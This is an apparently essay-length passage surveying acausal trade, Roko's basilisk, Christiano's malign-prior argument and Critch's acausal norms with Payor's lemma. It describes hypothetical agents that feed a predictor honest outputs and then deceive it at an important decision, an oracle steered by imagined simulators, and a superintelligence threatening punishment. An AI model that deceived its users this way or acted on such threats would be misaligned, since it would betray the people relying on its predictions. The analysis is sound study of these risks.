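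Wei Dai connected such weights with probability in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, which considers four accounts of what it means to give a possible world a probability. The probability might be how strongly one believes that world is the only real one. If all possible worlds are real, it might be how strongly one believes one lives in that world. If reality comes in degrees, it might be how real that world is, which some people describe in terms of "reality fluid". Or all possible worlds might be real, and the probability might be how much one cares about that world.

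The fourth account sounds odd, but it is consistent with expected utility, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value. Someone who thinks one world is twice as likely as another will make the same choices as someone who thinks them equally real but cares twice as much about the first. Wei Dai leaned towards this account because all four need unequal weights, and any weights chosen before observing anything are arbitrary, which looks like a mistake in a belief but is acceptable in a value. Even a rule that favours worlds generated by short programs is arbitrary, because it depends on which computer the programs are written for.

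A commenter concluded that if the weights are only degrees of concern, then a creationist and an atheist differ only in taste, and anyone may as well care only about worlds where wishes come true. Wei Dai replied that moral philosophy would have to deal with the choice of weights, as it already does with the choice of values, and that there are still better and worse ways to act on whatever weights a person has. He also asked whether the commenter would put his savings into lottery tickets if someone proved to him that all possible worlds are real. If not, the commenter already cares more about orderly worlds than about lucky ones.

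This describes most people well, but it doesn't show that someone with other concerns is making a mistake. That matters a great deal for trade with mathematical worlds. The gardener who doesn't care about such worlds has overlooked no fact and broken no rule of reasoning. On this reading, the relevance claim holds only for people who care about merely mathematical minds. LessWrong has not settled the question. In 2022, someone who had just read Wei Dai's post asked in *What does probability really mean* whether the forum had reached a consensus. He had the impression that many people there preferred the caring view, about which he had reservations.

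### A threat from a machine nobody had built

The most notorious acausal bargain is a threat described in 2010 by a LessWrong user called Roko, who suggested that a future superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped create it. The prospect of punishment was supposed to make people help before the machine existed. Yudkowsky answered angrily in the comments, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. *Roko's basilisk*, on RationalWiki, quotes his later view that removing the post was "a huge mistake". The ban led many outsiders to think the forum believed the argument, but *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that other users did not generally accept it.

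One reply is that a threat gains its maker nothing if the target ignores it. Once the machine exists, people have already helped or not, so punishing them uses resources without furthering any plan. Some decision theories would still allow a machine to carry out such a threat, just as they allow an agent to keep an acausal promise. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* notes that this does not make agents who follow those theories open to blackmail. Yudkowsky holds that under his theories, "rational agents ignore blackmail threats". Such an agent needs to tell threats from offers. One test is to compare how each side fares under the bargain with how it would have fared if neither had thought of the other. The gardeners' bargain leaves both sides better off than they would have been, while Roko's leaves the target worse off.

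The reply works well if the machine can predict each person separately. Suppose 10 people in 100 would give in, the machine gains 20 units from each of them, and it loses 1 unit for each person it punishes. If it punished the other 90, it would gain 200 units and lose 90. If it could tell in advance who would ignore it, it would avoid that loss by leaving them alone. But a machine that can't tell people apart, and applies the same rule to everyone, may still gain overall by punishing all who refuse, in which case those who ignored it would suffer because others were afraid.

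Even then, punishing people benefits the machine only if their fear depends on what it will actually do. Nobody in 2010 could inspect the reasoning of a machine that did not exist, so a frightened reader would have been just as frightened if the eventual machine was never going to punish anyone. In the break-even sum, *d* is therefore close to zero, and the machine can keep the benefit of the fear without punishing anyone. According to the Alignment Forum, carrying out such a threat would also require a great deal of shared information and trust between the two sides. Yudkowsky warned in a 2010 comment, reproduced in IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, that thinking about blackmailers in enough detail is the only thing that gives them a motive. If so, the vagueness of everyone's ideas about superintelligence gave them some protection.

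### Agents with opposite demands

The other reply is that anyone can imagine a machine with the opposite demand, which punishes people who did help. Commenters on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* apply this to trading partners generally. One commenter suspects that for every partner someone recommends, there are any number of rivals who want something different, like the gods Pascal left out when he argued that it was prudent to believe in his own. Another thinks that only one in 10¹⁰⁰ possible civilisations might care about apples in a given spot, and that half of those might want the spot kept clear. On those figures, the question is not worth thinking about.

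Opposite demands cancel only if they are evenly matched, because enormous stakes can turn a tiny imbalance into a strong reason to act. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.0010 to a machine that punishes people for not helping and 0.0009 to one that punishes people for helping, and either punishment would leave her a million units worse off. Multiplying the difference of 0.0001 by a million gives an expected 100 units in favour of helping. If helping would leave her 1 unit worse off, she should still help.

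She is protected because she has no grounds for giving one machine a probability of 0.0010 and the other 0.0009. When she has made up both machines, any such difference comes from her imagination, and she would be foolish to act on it. Evidence can justify a difference, though. People build machines for a purpose, and few would build one that punishes its own supporters. That is a reason to give Roko's machine somewhat more weight than its opposite, so the case against his threat has to rest mainly on the lack of dependence. The objection also fails against Oesterheld's partners, for a similar reason. Evolution probably produces more creatures that return favours than creatures that reward injuries, so their demands have no equally likely opposites.

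The objection is strongest against partners known only to be possible. For them, only the weights could favour one demand over its opposite. Someone who adopted a fixed rule for weighting every possible program could no longer treat the opposing demands as equal, and would have to calculate which of them the rule favoured.

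## Minds inside the simplest programs: the malign prior argument, 2016 to 2025

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff published the best-known rule for weighting every possible program, as an answer to the problem of induction, or how past observations can justify predictions. In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that anyone who used this rule to make decisions might hand control of their decisions to agents in other possible universes. His argument is the most exact version of the claim that hypothetical minds are entering the physical world, because he specifies where those minds are and how they would act on us.

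### The universal prior

Suppose every program is a string of zeros and ones, and no complete program is the beginning of another. The universal prior assigns to a string of data *x* the probability

*P*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|)

where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. As *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, dividing one such probability by another gives a prediction. The chance that the next symbol will be *a* is *P*(*xa*)/*P*(*x*).

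In a simplified example, only two programs print strings beginning with 0101: a 10-bit program that repeats 01 forever, and a 13-bit program that prints 0101 followed by endless ones. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the shorter program counts eight times as much, and the next symbol will be 0 with probability 8/9. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program is ruled out. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any finite data, but the same principle applies. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, and its running time makes no difference.

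This rule limits how often the predictor can be badly wrong. If a program *n* bits long generates the data, it contributes 2^(−*n*) to *P*(*x*) however long the data grow, so *P*(*x*) never falls below that figure. Each time something happens to which the predictor gave one chance in a thousand, *P*(*x*) shrinks a thousandfold, or about 10 bits. If the program is 1,000 bits long, this can happen at most a hundred times. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states the general result that anyone who collects enough observations from a computable source can predict it accurately with such a mixture.

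Wei Dai noted that the weights such rules assign depend on the programming language. If an interpreter for one language takes 1,000 bits to write in another, the same program may be 1,000 bits longer in the second language, which makes its weight 2^1000 times smaller. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) considers two standard defences. The first is that users of different languages come to agree as data accumulate. The second is that computers can approximate the prior, although they cannot calculate it exactly. Neth argues that these defences conflict, because the approximations do not always come to agree.

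### How agents could shape a prediction

Christiano's argument reached a wider audience through Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A short program can describe an entire universe. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine which cells of an endless grid are live or dead at each tick, yet very complicated patterns develop.
2. Some of these universes will eventually contain agents with preferences, because evolution is a simple process that probably occurs in many of them. The agents will tend to spread and take control of their surroundings.
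3. A program needs a rule for reading data out of the universe it describes. It might print the state of one particular cell every thousand ticks.
4. Agents who understand their own physics can work out which reading rules are simplest, and take control of the cells that those rules would read.
5. They study other universes and look for someone who uses the prior to make an important decision. They then make their chosen cells reproduce the data that person has observed, so their program survives while rival programs fail to match the data.
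6. When the decision comes, they change the output to suit themselves, and the user's prediction changes with it.

The user might ask her predictor which program to write and run next. Agents who could shift the prediction might get her to write a program that contains them, which Xu describes as a way to "break into" our universe. Her predictor would compute what the agents do and her computer would run the program, so all the causes would be in her own universe and the argument doesn't need the existence claim.

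In the malign prior argument, unlike in Roko's threat, the agents' decisions also affect what their target predicts, because an ideal user of the universal prior takes every program's output into account.

The agents still have to compete with programs that predict our world directly. To predict what a camera will record, such a program might simulate our universe from its beginning and then pick out the camera. The laws of physics may be short, but picking out one camera on one planet takes a long description. A program might be shorter if it describes a simpler universe whose inhabitants pick out the camera themselves.

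Xu compares this to an invented programming language in which the programmer must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add a command that runs it. If the language had safety features that Python lacks, programs shortened this way would bypass them.

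In Christiano's argument, a program that gives honest predictions at first and deceptive ones later need not be longer than one that stays honest. The program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe and a rule for reading it. Minds in that universe develop the plan to deceive later, as people develop plans in ours, so no one has to write the plan into the program and it adds nothing to the program's length.

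### Xu's estimates in bits

Xu put rough numbers on the argument. All of them are guesses, and he was openly unsure of several.

| Quantity | Xu's guess | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 4 bytes | 32 |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | 64 |
| Rule for reading the output | 2 bytes | 16 |
| A universe with agents, allowing for error | 10 to 1,000 bytes | 80 to 8,000 |
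| Observations that fix the user's situation | 1,000,000 bytes | 8,000,000 |
| Gain from targeting favourable users | a factor of a million to a billion | 20 to 30 |
| Gain from targeting important decisions | a factor of 1,000 | 10 |

The first figure comes from programmers who compete to write the shortest code. They have written the Game of Life in 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another, and a friend told Xu that the 6-byte version contains about 4 bytes of information. The second figure, 64 bits, is what it takes to specify an eight-by-eight square of cells, and it has much weaker support. Xu's evidence that such a small pattern could lead to intelligent life consists of two patterns that are nothing like minds: a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and, in a variant of the game, a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself.

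The gains in the last two rows come from specialisation. No predictor can do well in every possible world, and agents who want influence have no reason to try. They can focus on users whose version of the prior happens to give the agents' universe a short description. If one user in a million qualifies, the agents can devote a million times as much predictive effort to each of those users, which gains 20 bits. Ignoring all unimportant decisions gains another 10 bits.

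Together that makes 30 to 40 bits, which multiplies the agents' weight by a factor between a billion and a trillion. Whether this is enough depends on how much longer the agents' program would be than the best honest one without these gains. If it would be 20 bits longer, a gain of 30 bits would put the agents ahead by 10, and they would outweigh the honest program by about a thousand to one. If it would be 100 bits longer, the same gain would leave them 70 bits behind, with less than one part in 10²¹ of the total weight. Xu doesn't estimate the length of the honest program, so we can't tell from these figures which case is closer to the truth.

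The million bytes do not fill that gap. Xu reasons that only programs at least as long as the observations will survive, so a universe with agents would take up a tiny part of the available length. But a short program can print a very long string, and the argument relies on short programs that generate universes. Even if the observations could not be compressed this way, the honest program would have the same length available. Xu acknowledges that this step may have the reasoning backwards. A later reviewer of his post asked for a comparison that nobody had made, between the number of universes full of agents and the number of people using the prior, among programs of a given length.

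Xu could answer that one success is enough. He points out that the argument needs only one universe with interested agents, as long as it is simple compared with the honest alternatives.

### A real world and its simulated copy

Cole Wyeth, who studies idealised reasoners of this kind, used to think that reasoning with the universal prior was correct. On that view, if the prior gave a high probability to our being in someone's simulation, we should too, and nobody would have deceived us. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains why he no longer finds that answer sufficient. He calls the user's world Predictoria and the agents' world Adversaria.

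Wei Dai had offered a way to compare the two in reply to one of Wyeth's earlier posts. Let *K* stand for the length of the shortest description of something, and suppose that both worlds have the same laws of physics. There are then two ways to describe what the user observes:

- As the real Predictoria: *K*(laws) + *K*(Predictoria's starting state) + *K*(pointer to the user's planet)
- As a simulation: *K*(laws) + *K*(Adversaria's starting state) + *K*(pointer to the simulation)

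The laws add the same length to both descriptions, and the starting states may be equally simple. Adversaria's history, including its simulation technology, follows from the laws and the starting state, so it needs no separate description. That leaves only the pointers to compare. Wei Dai imagines Adversaria running a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each about as easy to describe as the original, and concludes that together they would far outweigh the original.

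However, singling out one item among a trillion normally takes about 40 bits, which divides each copy's weight by about a trillion. A trillion copies together then have about the same weight as one copy would on its own. Wyeth made the same point to a commenter about a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations instead of one. To gain anything, the simulators would have to make some of the copies unusually easy to single out.

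The pointer to the user changed Wyeth's mind. The universal prior treats observations as a bare stream of data, which could as easily come from inside a star as from an observer. An honest program has to use bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. The simulators care only about decision-makers, so a pointer that goes through Adversaria can omit much of this information. We know that anyone making predictions about our universe must be part of it, but the prior does not include that knowledge. Wyeth came to see this omission as a real fault that simulators might exploit.

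He expects the fault to matter less over time. A hypothesis in which the simulators interfere at a particular moment has to specify that moment, and only about two million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer. As history goes on without interference, easily described moments become rare, and people in Predictoria should eventually conclude that nobody will interfere. Wei Dai had suggested that simulators could slow this down by ending each simulation soon after interfering and starting another from an untouched copy. Wyeth agrees that fear of Adversaria might influence decisions, especially important ones, for many years.

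He also lists what has to be true of Adversaria for the argument to work:

- Its laws and starting state must be simple.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If a program had to contain a ready-made description of intelligence, it could use that description to point to the user directly, without Adversaria.
- This must happen fairly early, because it may take many bits to specify a late time.
- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other mathematical worlds, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
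- They must have enough computing power for the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with similar civilisations, which could find it hard to reason about one another.

Predictoria, for its part, must be computable and preferably simple, and its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria.

The list is long, but because the prior includes every program, the argument can still hold if few civilisations meet all the conditions. If only one in 256 did, the agents would lose 8 bits. The condition about caring is the most interesting for the relevance claim, because the simulators, like the gardeners, would have to decide what machines in a merely mathematical world are worth to them. If indifference to such worlds is more reasonable, few civilisations would make the attempt.

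Wyeth compares the argument to a case for intelligent design that might appeal to a dualist, someone who thinks of her mind as separate from the physical world. She is surprised to be a thinking being rather than a rock. She concludes that a thinking creator interested in minds like hers probably made the universe, and that she had better find out what he wants in case he punishes her. Wyeth once assumed that favouring simple explanations would rule out both arguments. He now thinks that the universal prior gives this kind of reasoning more weight than people would, because it doesn't include the assumption that a physical machine makes the predictions. He still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

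### What agents inside a program can know

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised doubts about the malign prior argument in August 2024, in one of ten posts in LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments*. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so agents in a computable universe can't calculate it or simulate someone who does. They could simulate people who use a computable approximation, but a practical approximation would favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that simulates billions of years of history before printing anything useful is extremely slow. The agents would therefore have hardly any influence over the practical methods they can simulate, even though they would have influence over the ideal one.

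Defenders reply that one can reason about a process without running it. An expert advising a government can guess which signs of competence officials trust, and display them, without simulating the government. Physicists draw conclusions about systems too large for any computer to simulate. These examples make rough manipulation plausible, but Christiano's agents must match a user's data closely before they can mislead her, and such a close match is much harder to achieve by general reasoning.

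The argument also faces a problem of self-reference, because the agents are modelling a predictor that is modelling them. One way to handle this is with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult it and randomises whenever a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, examines an optimal predictor of this kind, whose forecasts can be used in the hypotheses it weighs. This removes the logical obstacle for idealised agents, although no computer can fully implement the oracle. In the comments on Xu's post, Christiano had suspected that using a reflective oracle would not change the malign prior problem.

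It is less clear whether agents could send a message through such an oracle. If they ask what the user will receive and then always send the opposite, the only consistent forecast is a coin toss, and their message is noise. They do better if they go along with the forecast. Suppose there are 2^100 possible messages and only two are consistent with everyone's behaviour. The message then carries 99 bits, but the agents can't be sure which of the two the oracle will return.

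Another objection is that the agents could not find their own output, even with unlimited computing power. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, might run their universe on one set of tapes and write its output to a separate tape that nothing in the universe can read. Suppose the inhabitants know their physics perfectly and know that 80 instructions govern the output, each of which may write a 0, a 1 or nothing. There are 3⁸⁰ ways to fill in those instructions, about 10³⁸, so guessing the whole set at random carries a penalty of about 127 bits. For every machine that prints a 1 when the inhabitants light a beacon, there is an equally simple one that prints a 0.

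Christiano answers that the agents don't have to guess the whole set. Most output rules produce garbage and are irrelevant, and agents can write the same message in many places at once, from the arrangement of stars to the most energetic events in their universe. The problem also applies to honest programs, because the camera's data are magnetic marks on a hard drive on a moving planet, and nobody designed them to be extracted by a short program. This is a good reply to the claim that the agents are helpless, but the size of their advantage would still depend on the details of the machine.

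The simplest reading rule starts at the first tick, long before any agents evolve. But a program can specify some very late times briefly. Writing 10^100 takes only a few characters, while a typical number of that size takes about 332 bits. Agents could wait for such a round-numbered tick to transmit.

The agents would also have to want to simulate other universes, which uses resources they could devote to things they value at home. Xu replies that the resources needed are largely fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, and that some civilisations will have far more computing power than others. He concedes that the resources needed would rise sharply if a user's decision depended on the exact details of her history.

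Opposite demands need not cancel out under a fixed prior. If one civilisation's universe takes 10 fewer bits to describe than its rival's, that civilisation has about a thousand times the rival's influence. Even a hundred equally simple civilisations with different goals need not block one another. Each could act with a probability of 1% and receive, on average, one hundredth of the gains, or they could form a coalition through acausal trade.

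Xu also suggests two defences. The user could let precise details of history determine the language in which she measures program length, so that agents who can't reconstruct those details won't know whether she is worth targeting. They would then lose the 20 to 30 bits they hoped to gain by choosing favourable users. Alternatively, everyone who understands the argument could refuse to use the prior, so that the agents have no reason to try to influence anyone through it. That works only if no civilisation uses the prior before noticing the danger.

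### Accurate predictions and bad decisions

The limit on how often the prior can be badly wrong seems to rule out lasting manipulation in computable worlds. In a review of Xu's post, John Wentworth argues that agents who distort the prior's predictions lose their influence in all such worlds, given enough data. The guarantee doesn't cover a world whose events depend on the predictor's own output, since no computer could generate such a world. Wentworth therefore sees the malign prior as a symptom of a more general failure to handle predictors that are part of the world they predict.

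Christiano replied that the agents could behave well until an important decision on which the user will never get feedback. The guarantee allows this. If the shortest program for the user's world were a million bytes long, the predictor could give the truth one chance in a thousand about 800,000 times before reaching the limit, and the agents might need only one of those occasions. Christiano still agreed that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He thought that anyone whose predictor contains agents much smarter than herself should have avoided that situation for other reasons.

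Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument almost entirely without the universal prior. Suppose people build an honest, superintelligent oracle and ask whether their president would be more satisfied in ten years if they went to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation or gave in to its demands. By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice. But the oracle calculates that simulations of such moments take few resources to run and that there may be millions for every real one, so it is probably in a simulation. It also estimates that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens' and would reward advice to surrender by showing it a satisfied president. It therefore predicts that surrender will satisfy the president, and the real humans surrender.

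Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for each real one, but the real one affects a trillion times as many resources as each simulated one. The oracle is right that it is almost certainly in a simulation. Yet the real decision matters a million times as much as all the simulated ones together, so people who care about the total result should act as if they were in the real world. This is close to Wei Dai's idea that weights on possible worlds measure how much one cares about them. In the comments on Xu's post, Christiano similarly suggests choosing actions by their expected value and using induction only to work out their consequences. Malign hypotheses might then dominate a person's expectations about her own experiences without dominating the things she values.

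The remedy depends on knowing what is at stake in each world. A commenter on Wyeth's post objects that every decision theory relies on a model of the situation, so a manipulated prior would mislead all of them. Matolcsi's reply to the oracle still works if the person already knows that real decisions have much larger effects than simulated ones. Like most of the other writers, though, he doubts that any of this will matter in practice, at least for some time.

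### Kosoy's diagnosis

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI, disagrees with the view that the problem comes from the strangeness of the universal prior. In her review of Xu's post, she imagines seven wizards who summon an enormously intelligent being to save their world. The being wakes without memories, soon masters the world's physics and could easily help. But it wonders why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea, which the world's physics doesn't explain. It works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate a world like this one from exactly its point of view. It concludes that it is in such a simulation, and sets out to please the simulators instead of the wizards.

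To reach this conclusion, the being had to favour simple explanations, reason well enough about other possible civilisations, and be what Kosoy calls cartesian, meaning that its hypotheses had to explain its own stream of observations. A cartesian agent needs both the laws of physics and bridge rules, which specify how the physical world produces what it observes. Bridge rules take fewer bits to specify in the simulation hypothesis than in the true one, because the simulators have chosen to focus on the agent. Since any powerful reasoner must favour simple explanations, Kosoy thinks the danger would extend to neural networks that were capable enough and cartesian.

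One commenter doubted that people reason like this, and was confident that no argument about simulators would make him stab his family. Kosoy answered that people have done counterintuitive things because they believed in heaven and hell, and that the commenter might feel differently if a theory of simulators explained detailed facts of physics that nothing else could. Such an explanation would be a strong reason to believe the theory, but nobody has one.

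Her proposed remedy is infra-Bayesian physicalism. Infra-Bayesianism is a way of reasoning about a world too complicated for any of the agent's exact hypotheses to fit. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts one bit a day and has no idea what determines the bits on odd-numbered days. An ordinary Bayesian might treat those bits as fair coin tosses, and would be wrong if only a third of them turned out to be ones. An infra-Bayesian uses a set of probability distributions, which can include the correct one without identifying it, and looks for a policy that does well even under the worst distribution in the set.

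The physicalist part makes the hypotheses describe the universe itself rather than the agent's observations, so they need no bridge rules. Kosoy asks what a story about simulators could explain about the laws of physics that the laws don't already explain. If it explains nothing more, the story loses its enormous advantage over the truth. She describes the result as a formal version of updateless choice with a more careful account of what the agent values.

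Kosoy claims only that this should weaken malign hypotheses enough for other safeguards to work, such as a rule that a machine must ask for help unless it is nearly certain. Christiano doubts that it weakens them enough. If malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability, a rule like that fails, so the true hypothesis has to come within about 30 bits of them. He also thinks that removing bridge rules takes away only one of the agents' advantages and leaves their ability to target important decisions. Kosoy suspects that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree with one another, which would protect users whose machines reason as they do, but she had not proved this when she wrote the comment.

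### From the ideal prior to a working machine

Nobody can use the ideal prior, so it can't mislead anyone directly. Christiano's argument shows at most that it would mislead an imaginary user if some simple universe contained suitable agents and the honest program were long enough. Applying the argument to a machine requires showing that the machine shares the relevant features of the ideal prior.

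A limit on running time removes the most important one. A commenter under Wyeth's post describes a computable version that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each after a fixed number of steps. It keeps a similar guarantee, because its total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor within the limits by at most that predictor's length in bits. Another commenter points out that any realistic time limit would exclude a full simulation of our universe. It would also exclude most universes in which agents take billions of years to evolve, so such agents could have influence only if they appeared some other way.

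The speed prior is a gentler restriction that adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of a program's running time. A program that runs for 2^100 steps loses 100 bits, more than twice what Xu's agents gain by choosing their targets. However, Xu reports an argument by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger that even fast programs might be malign. The quickest way to solve a problem may be to search for another program that solves it, and that program need not be fast or share the user's goals.

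Such a program might contain a mind, but unlike Christiano's agents, that mind would have no universe of its own and no history before the search, and it would exist because someone ran the search on a physical computer. According to Xu, Christiano applies roughly the same argument to the assumptions implicit in neural networks, the technology behind language models. Whether trained networks develop goals of their own is an important question, but people can investigate it without any theory of other universes.

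LessWrong's index of the debate, last edited in February 2026, lists no post later than Wyeth's from April 2025. Mathematicians have continued to study the universal prior, but mostly for other purposes and with less precision than this dispute requires. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that researchers commonly replace one version of the prior with another that agrees with it up to a constant factor. This is harmless for studying long-run behaviour, but a constant factor of a billion is 30 bits, which is as much as Xu's agents could hope to gain by choosing the most favourable users.

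## The 2023 exchange: norms among possible civilizations, and the jungle

Roko's machine and the agents of the malign prior argument both gain at someone else's expense. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, thinks such cases give a misleading picture of how civilisations out of contact would treat one another. He posted *Acausal normalcy* on LessWrong on 3 March 2023, partly to reassure people. A few people had told him that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of someone they knew, and he blamed the habit of dwelling on the worst trades imaginable.

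### Arguing instead of simulating

In the story Critch wanted to replace, an advanced civilisation simulates another to find out what it would do, while the other is simulating the first. This leads to the endless loop Oesterheld had warned about. Critch points out that reasoning takes much less computation than simulation. A historian can work out that two medieval ports would both have wanted a rule against piracy without re-enacting life in either. Civilisations could likewise write out arguments about each other, and some of these arguments end after a few lines even though each side is reasoning about the other's reasoning.

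Critch also thinks that a civilisation should stop looking for a single partner. Making paperclips for one distant agent that values them would please few others, whereas a policy that many civilisations value could earn favours from all of them. Civilisations can also influence what others tolerate, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade, as countries do with embargoes. Critch therefore describes an acausal society with norms. He thinks moral philosophers have, roughly, been discovering those norms all along by asking what anyone who reflected on right and wrong would agree to.

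Critch thinks the most likely norms concern boundaries, which he defines as approximate causal separations between regions of physical space or of an abstract space such as a computer network. His examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means acting across it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. This covers norms like "ask before you enter my home" but not "copy this season's fashions." He expects such norms to be widespread because moral beings could hardly exist or function without boundaries, though he leaves the full argument for later.

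One of the norms he suggests is that civilisations with no causal link to ours should get our consent before they invade our surroundings with copies of themselves. If hypothetical minds could enter the physical world and most of them followed this norm, most would wait for our consent.

Critch's argument has the same form whether the other civilisations are very far away or merely possible, so it can be stated without claiming that possible civilisations exist. But it does require their conduct to depend acausally on ours, because if distant civilisations would respect our boundaries whatever we did, our good conduct would gain us nothing from them. One commenter saw a related difficulty in giving up simulation. In the older account, each side simulates the other and responds to what it sees, which creates a dependence between agents who would otherwise have none. Without simulations, a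 civilisation can count only on those who already reason as it does.

### Payor's lemma

Critch's example of an argument that ends is a short theorem by James Payor. Critch published it in February 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* and explained it in everyday language a month later in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*.

Let *x* be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". An arrow means "if … then". A turnstile, ⊢, in front of a statement means that the group's system of logic proves it. A box, □, is a symbol within the system's own language that means "the system can prove", so □*x* means "the group can prove that it will cooperate".

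The statement □*x* → *x* then means that if the group can prove it will cooperate, it really will. Critch calls this trustworthiness. A group could fail to be trustworthy in this sense, because its proof-checking software might have bugs or its members might misunderstand themselves. Payor's lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*.

In words, if a group provably cooperates whenever it has verified that it is trustworthy, then it cooperates. The proof uses two rules, necessitation and distributivity. Necessitation means that whenever the system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. Distributivity means that if "*P* implies *Q*" and *P* are both provable, then *Q* is provable too.

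| | Formula | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. | If *x* is true, then "if anything at all, then *x*" is true as well. |
| 2 | ⊢ □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy. | Line 1 and the two rules |
| 3 | ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates. | The lemma's assumption |
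| 4 | ⊢ □*x* → *x* | The group is trustworthy. | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) | The group is provably trustworthy. | Line 4 and necessitation |
| 6 | ⊢ *x* | The group cooperates. | Lines 3 and 5 |

At line 4, the argument avoids the endless loop without anyone having to simulate anyone else. Provable cooperation leads to provable trustworthiness, which leads to cooperation. So provable cooperation leads to cooperation, which is what trustworthiness means.

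Critch applies the lemma to three agents, each with its own system of logic. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that "if all three of us can prove that everyone will cooperate, then everyone will". When all three can prove this, all three cooperate, which gives the assumption in line 3. From that assumption, the lemma proves that all three cooperate. An older method using Löb's theorem takes about eighteen lines instead of six.

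### How far the lemma is from real agents

The lemma works for any statement *x*, so all six lines are just as valid if *x* is "everyone in the group burns the neighbours' crops". A commenter on Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) points out that line 4 describes a group that does whatever it has concluded it will do, which is useful when *x* is good but a harmful kind of fatalism when *x* is bad. So the lemma can explain how civilisations might settle on a norm without simulating each other, but it gives no reason to expect the norm to be respect for boundaries.

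The same commenter compares the lemma to an assurance contract, in which people promise to fund a project if enough others promise too. If everybody signs, the project is funded. The lemma likewise shows what happens once every agent follows the right conditional rule, but it doesn't show that agents in another universe follow that rule.

The agents in these proofs also have abilities that no real agent has. They know one another's rules exactly, and the box covers proofs of any length, including proofs too long to write down in the lifetime of the universe. Unlimited proofs lead to odd results. By the ordinary logic of "if … then", a member of Critch's group should also cooperate if it can prove that no argument for cooperation exists. One reader of his February post thought that no sensible agent would build such a self-destructive rule into itself. Someone replied that the situation can't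 arise, because a consistent system of this kind can never prove that something has no proof, but admitted that two oddities of the formalism might be cancelling out.

Critch (2016) made some progress towards realistic agents by proving a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources, which allows two differently written programs to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Some earlier methods required each program to check that the other was identical to it, so a trivial difference in the code would have prevented cooperation. In 2023 Critch was working on a similar version of Payor's lemma but had not yet written out the calculations.

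Uncertainty is a further obstacle. Demski notes that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is very sensitive to which system of logic each agent uses, even when both agents are confident that both systems are sound. According to LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, some researchers hope the lemma will carry over to agents who reason with probabilities. It has a good chance of doing so because its proof needs only the two rules, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out. Demski proved a probabilistic version in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* in March 2023, but wasn't satisfied that its assumptions were reasonable. In November 2025 he still didn't know how to turn the idea into a general method for making decisions.

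People who can read each other's programs often do something much cruder. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma and could read each other's code. Many just searched the opponent's code for text that meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan admits that this doesn't quite make sense on close examination, presumably because a cheat could include the same text, but he thinks it can be better than nothing for a program with little computing power. Civilisations out of contact couldn't use this method, because they have no code to inspect.

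### Norms or a merger

Under Critch's post, Wei Dai asked why civilisations would adopt norms at all. Each could instead work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function (which assigns a number to every outcome), and merge that function with everyone else's. They would then all serve one combined goal.

Critch replied that agreeing to merge makes a civilisation vulnerable, so it must first decide when, how and how far to merge. The method of combining the civilisations' payoffs matters a great deal. Suppose two civilisations, North and South, are choosing between three joint plans, and each would get 0 without a deal.

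| Plan | Value to North | Value to South | Sum | Product | Sum if South inflates its values a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 110 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 505 |
| R | 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 701 |

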